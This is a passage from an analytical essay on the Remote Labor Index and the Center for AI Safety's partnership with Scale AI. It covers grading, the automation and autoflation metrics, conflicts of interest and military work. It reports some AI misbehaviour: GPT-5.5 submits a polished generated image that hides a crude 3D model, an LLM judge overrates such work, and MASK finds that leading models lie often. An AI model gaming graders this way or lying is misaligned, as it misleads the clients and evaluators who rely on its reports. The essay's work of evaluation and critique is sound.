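Some accounts give 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, explains that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. The model had passed 35 of them, or 16.1%. The later figure of 15.8% fits 38 passes out of 240, so the testers presumably finished the run and Fable 5 passed three of the remaining 22.

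The last figure in the table is the most striking, but it is unclear who graded the projects behind it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and announced it in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic does not name the grader in its benchmark table and refers readers to a separate technical document for the methods. Scale Labs probably graded the projects, since it runs the manual grading for the index, and Anthropic marks a robotics test in the same table as run internally but does not mark the index that way.

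This evidence is indirect, and the results depend heavily on the grader. The LLM judge that the Center for AI Safety tried overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. It also passed 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's projects, while human graders passed 8.3%. The judge could not operate professional software well enough to catch shortcuts in newer models' work. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, which a grader could see only by opening the 3D file.

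If people graded Fable 5.2's work to the same standard, the increase is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error on 99 projects out of 240 is about six points either way. Anthropic's previous model, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. The same table shows large gains in reading charts, from 44.8% to 73.4%, and in controlling a simulated robot, from 27.6% to 64.9%. Much of the index is visual work, and Mazeika and colleagues attributed many early failures to agents that could not check what they had made. Better vision could therefore plausibly explain the increase, although Anthropic's results do not isolate its effect.

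Both the models and the setup used to test them improved between 2025 and 2026. At the launch, GPT-5 completed four projects with one scaffold and two with another. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety switched to the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and added the ability to operate a computer through its screen. It gave each model more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip where needed. A second agent criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it repeatedly. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which cost more to use.

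These changes make the scores a better measure of what AI can do at a given time. But they also mean that the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects a combination of better models, better software and more money. Running an older model on the new setup would help separate these effects, but the center's update includes no such result.

### What "automation" means here

An automation rate of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work or replace that share of freelancers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued in February 2026 that even high scores would not show that AI could automate whole occupations. The index's design supports this, because it leaves out projects that require contact with a client, such as tutoring, and work that depends on a team, such as project management. Every brief is also complete from the start, whereas a working designer often has to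 find out what the client wants and make changes. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a model scoring 100% might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded.

The rate also leaves out cost. The researchers have a second measure for this, which they call autoflation:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest acceptable method for each project) / (total cost using only people)

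Suppose three projects cost $200, $200 and $600 when people do them, and an AI completes one of the $200 projects for $50. The total falls from $1,000 to $850, so autoflation is 15%, while the automation rate is 33%. The formula leaves out the money a client would spend on failed AI attempts and the time needed to find out which attempts succeeded. With a limit of $150, a failed attempt could cost three-quarters of the median project's price.

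The score also can't be converted into a length of task that AI can handle. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern on the index, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as tasks took professionals longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still failed at transcribing music.

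The index does show that AI can now complete many more real, well-specified projects than it could in 2025. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review of the model, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) considers this result enough to show that Fable 5.2 can do tasks that were previously impossible for AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. The two findings are compatible, because a model that completes four projects in ten is useful to a client who can check the results, but an employer needs someone who gets nearly all of them right.

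## Whether the partnership compromises a safety nonprofit

Scale AI manages the people whose grades decide scores on the Remote Labor Index, so anyone who relies on those scores also relies on the company. Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, was also an adviser to Scale from November 2024, probably until November 2026. Few critics have written about the partnership itself. Apart from a complaint about one of Hendrycks's investments, the main objections can be inferred from the facts, but no named opponent has defended them in print.

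### An adviser on $12 a year

Goldman (2024) reported the appointment in Fortune on November 13, 2024, in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*. Hendrycks told the magazine that he had been working with Scale on research and evaluations for the past year and held no equity in the company. Scale paid him $12 a year, compared with the $1 he received from xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023. A March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *Dan Hendrycks* gives the Scale salary as one dollar. Hendrycks's own figure of $12 is the better one, though the two may have the same origin, since $12 a year is a dollar a month.

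Hendrycks took $1 in pay and no shares at xAI to avoid conflicts of interest, according to Time's *Dan Hendrycks*. In 2024, he played a large part in drafting SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards for advanced AI, while he was an investor in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing AI models. Critics, whom Goldman does not name, alleged a conflict because the bill would have required developers to use such tools. Hendrycks replied on X that he would divest and continue as an unpaid adviser. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

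The complaint about Gray Swan was that a law Hendrycks helped write could have raised the value of the company, which he partly owned. He had no equity in Scale, so he had no similar way to profit from the joint tests.

Hendrycks has probably left his advisory role at Scale. An undated biography from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, lists him as an adviser to xAI and Scale (*Dan Hendrycks*). When he appeared on a panel at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on November 18, 2026, the moderator said he had advised several AI companies on safety until hours earlier (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). The article does not name the companies, but his known advisory roles were at xAI, Scale and Gray Swan, so they most likely included Scale.

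### The declaration in *Nature*

*Nature* received the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, on May 7, 2025, about six months after Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale. The paper declares no competing interests. Its author list shows that many contributors worked at Scale, but it places Hendrycks at CAIS and does not mention his role at the company.

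*Nature*'s disclosure policy covers roles like Hendrycks's. In February 2018, it began asking authors about non-financial interests as well as financial ones, according to The Publication Plan's *nature journals ask for disclosure of non financial conflicts of interest* (2018). One of the journal's examples was an unpaid advisory position in a commercial organization. Hendrycks's role was technically paid, at $12 a year, but it is closer to that example than to a consulting contract.

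According to The Publication Plan, authors are "asked (and expected)" to disclose such ties. Nature Portfolio, the group of journals to which *Nature* belongs, has a milder policy, which is to "encourage" authors to declare unpaid roles that might have a bearing on publication. Authors judge for themselves whether a role has such a bearing. A declaration would therefore have been in keeping with the policy, but its absence does not establish a breach. The Center for AI Safety did not hide the role either, since its press page links to Goldman's article.

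### Military contracts and data workers

Scale was already well into its military work when Hendrycks joined. In February 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office chose the company to develop ways of testing language models for military use. On November 4, nine days before Goldman's report, Scale announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 adapted for tasks such as planning operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses.

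In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, awarded Scale a prototype contract for Thunderforge. The system uses AI agents to help military staff plan operations and test the plans in simulations. The US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific were to use it first. CNBC described the deal as worth millions of dollars. Later that year Scale won a $99 million research contract from the Army and an agreement worth up to $100 million with the Pentagon's AI office.

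People who do Scale's data work have complained about their pay and conditions. In August 2023 the Washington Post interviewed 36 current and former freelancers in the Philippines who had worked for Remotasks, a platform that Scale owns. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or canceled payments for work they had finished. Scale replied that such problems were rare and that it was improving its payment system.

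US workers sued Scale AI in December 2024 and January 2025. Some alleged that Scale underpaid them by misclassifying them as contractors, and others that disturbing material had harmed them psychologically. Scale said that it complied with the law and worked to pay at least a local living wage. The US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale's pay practices in May 2025. The complaints are not about the four joint tests, but MASK's prompts and the index's grades come from similar paid human work.

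### Bias without money

Equity is only one reason an adviser might go easy on a company. Advisers may also want to keep their access, protect their coauthors' reputations, or continue a project that needs the company's staff. The last reason also applies to CAIS itself, regardless of any advisory role, because a public quarrel with Scale could end the manual grading of the Remote Labor Index. There are also personal links. Devin Kim, who became president of CAIS in June 2026, had been an engineer at Scale and then an early employee of xAI.

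Scale stood to gain from the appointment too. Goldman noted that it gave the company an adviser with connections across the industry and might strengthen its ties to the incoming Trump administration, since Hendrycks was close to Musk. A company that sells tests can also benefit from listing a well-known safety advocate as an adviser, even if the advocate changes nothing there.

MASK is the best available evidence on whether such ties softened CAIS's judgment, and it suggests they did not. When the paper appeared in March 2025, Hendrycks was advising xAI, yet xAI's Grok 2 had the highest lying rate of the ten leading models it featured. An adviser intent on protecting the company could have found reasons to leave that model out. But the joint tests did not rank Scale's own products, so they could not show whether CAIS would publish something that embarrassed its partner.

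On November 18, 2026, the day of the DealBook panel, CAIS complicated the question by releasing the MisAnthropic Statement, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS organized the statement and that it was published a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

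Commercial favoritism is an unlikely explanation for the statement, although Anthropic competes with xAI, where CAIS's president used to work, and with Meta, which owns 49% of Scale. Hendrycks's departure from his advisory posts that same day removes part of the concern, though CAIS must have prepared the statement while he still held them. The wide range of signatories also makes favoritism less likely, as does Hendrycks's call on the panel for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold. Such a pause would bind xAI and Meta as much as Anthropic and would presumably reduce demand for Scale's training data.

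### Ranking one's own customers

Scale earns money from developers whose models it ranks, and since June 2025 one of those developers has been its largest outside investor. Scale could in principle grade a customer's model generously, or sell a customer training data that closely resembles a test. CAIS's name on the test would make a skewed result look more trustworthy than it was.

How much this matters depends on who can check the score. CAIS and Scale published the WMDP questions, 2,500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and two-thirds of MASK. A developer or academic who doubts a result on these questions can rerun the test, which leaves Scale little room to distort the score. FutureHouse could audit the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam only because they were public.

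Outsiders can check far less of the Remote Labor Index. Only ten of its 240 projects are public, and scores depend on the judgment of graders whom Scale manages. Outsiders must also trust Scale, which sells training data, to keep the other 230 projects secret.

The published results show no obvious favoritism. Anthropic's models, not Meta's, had the index's highest scores in 2026. This is weak evidence because if graders passed two extra projects, a model's score would rise by less than one percentage point, and outsiders would not notice. CAIS could answer much of the objection by asking graders unconnected to Scale to regrade a random sample of projects without telling them which model did the work.

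Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties with the company over Meta's investment in it. Developers feared that their orders for training data would reveal their research plans to Meta. This concern is different from unfair grading, but both depend on whether Scale can keep Meta's interests separate from those of its clients.

### Working with a military supplier

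Hendrycks and his colleagues at CAIS divide catastrophic risks from AI into four kinds: malicious use, race dynamics, organizational failures and AI agents that escape control. An opponent of the partnership can argue from the second kind that if competition between militaries makes catastrophe more likely, and Scale equips one of the competitors, then by lending Scale its reputation, CAIS contributes to a danger it exists to reduce.

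The link between the joint tests and Scale's weapons business is weak. Scale has cited WMDP and Humanity's Last Exam when presenting its work with the government's AI Safety Institute, so the tests helped its standing with that agency. There is no public evidence that they helped Scale win a defense contract.

CAIS's leaders would also dispute that military AI simply adds to the danger. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks published in March 2025 with Wang and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, sets out a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The paper argues that a state about to gain overwhelming power through AI would threaten the survival of its rivals, which could respond by sabotaging the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centers. Since every state can foresee this, the paper argues, none has much to gain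 from racing for dominance, and it therefore opposes a US crash program to build superintelligence. It combines deterrence with controls that keep advanced chips and dangerous models from terrorists. It also calls for the United States to remain competitive, which includes securing its supply of drones and carefully bringing AI into military command.

When the paper appeared, Wang was running a company that sold AI to the Pentagon, and the Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge the same week. Such a company would benefit if the military followed the paper's advice to use more AI. The advice may still be right, but readers have reason to ask for arguments that would persuade someone without a contract. Hendrycks probably did not get his interest in the subject from Scale. In 2023, a year before he became Scale's adviser, Time reported his view that militaries would come to matter more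 than company laboratories.

By 2026 CAIS was doing security work in its own name. It announced the Frontier Security Institute, based in Washington, in *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). The institute's head, Isaac Harris, spent 23 years in the US Navy and later advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security. Its first subjects are how to secure advanced models, how military and intelligence staff test and use them, and how AI affects stability between states.

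Securing and testing models fits with a mission to reduce catastrophic risk. But the institute also aims to help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "acquire, govern, and utilize" frontier AI, and a supporter of CAIS could welcome help with governing while objecting to help with acquiring. The case for helping with both is that the agencies will adopt the technology anyway. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* describes a Pentagon that is already integrating AI thoroughly, with an "AI-First" strategy announced in January 2026. If adoption is going ahead regardless, competent advice probably makes it safer, but the advice could also speed adoption up, in which case CAIS would be adding to the race it warns about, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

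Leaving Scale would not resolve this disagreement, because the Frontier Security Institute belongs to CAIS and would continue without the company.

### Do capability tests belong in safety research?

WMDP and MASK measure dangers, while Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index measure how much models can do. Developers compete on capability tests like these two, and Anthropic, for example, published its newest model's scores on both. One can therefore object that a respected capability test gives developers a target, that meeting it leads to more powerful models sooner, and that a safety nonprofit should leave such work to others.

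CAIS has committed in *Research Projects* not to pursue research that makes models safer only by improving their general capabilities, which strengthens the objection. Its researchers gave a detailed reason for caution in *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains. They combined many models' results on general tests into a single capability score, then calculated how closely results on various safety tests correlated with it. Several popular safety tests, including one of truthfulness, correlated closely. A developer can report progress on safety on such a test merely by releasing a stronger model. The paper recommends that researchers report this correlation for any new safety test and design tests whose scores do not automatically rise with general capabilities.

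MASK meets this standard, since models trained with more computing tended to score lower on honesty. A low score on WMDP is the safe result, so a developer cannot improve it by making a model more knowledgeable. Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index would both fail as safety tests, because a more capable model does better on them almost by definition. But both papers describe their tests as measures of capability, so the tests are not safetywashing.

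The remaining worry is about targets. In a passage on the cost of long chains of reasoning, the *Nature* paper recommends that later models use computing power more efficiently as well as score higher on the exam. This reads as advice to developers on building better models, which is hard to reconcile with the rule on CAIS's website. Scale also has a commercial interest in the target, because it sells training material written by experts, which developers may buy to raise their scores on expert questions. No prominent critic appears to have made this argument, but it follows from Scale's business.

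The organizers argue that governments need to know what AI can do, and they describe Humanity's Last Exam as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers. This argument is stronger for the Remote Labor Index than for the exam. A government preparing for job losses needs to know how much paid work AI can complete, which earlier tests did little to show, whereas a high exam score has no such direct consequence. Neither test is likely to have sped developers up much, though, because they had plenty of other targets in 2025.

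### What the partnership made possible

Without Scale, CAIS would have had to find the exam's prize money and the index's graders elsewhere. A foundation might have supplied the money, but probably not trained graders. The likely alternatives were smaller tests or tests that developers ran on their own models, and self-testing creates a worse conflict of interest than any in this partnership.

The partners also opened much of their work to correction. After releasing Humanity's Last Exam, they invited public review and offered a bounty for errors. They responded to FutureHouse's audit by publishing an unflattering error estimate of their own. Outsiders can't check the private sets in this way, but many companies disclose much less about their benchmarks.

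The results were often unwelcome to Scale's customers. All the leading models in the MASK paper lied often, and agents failed nearly every project on the first Remote Labor Index, at a time when developers were promoting them as digital workers. A company that wanted only to please its clients would not have put its name to these findings. They were not wholly against Scale's interest, since low scores can help sell training data. But they gave the public information that developers had little reason to volunteer.

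These benefits came from the joint projects, which did not depend on Hendrycks's advisory post. When he took the post, CAIS and Scale had released WMDP eight months earlier and were already collecting questions for Humanity's Last Exam. He may have used the post to improve safety practices inside Scale, but neither he nor the company has described any such result. CAIS could have kept the joint projects without his taking the post, which paid $12 a year, and this would have removed the most personal objection.
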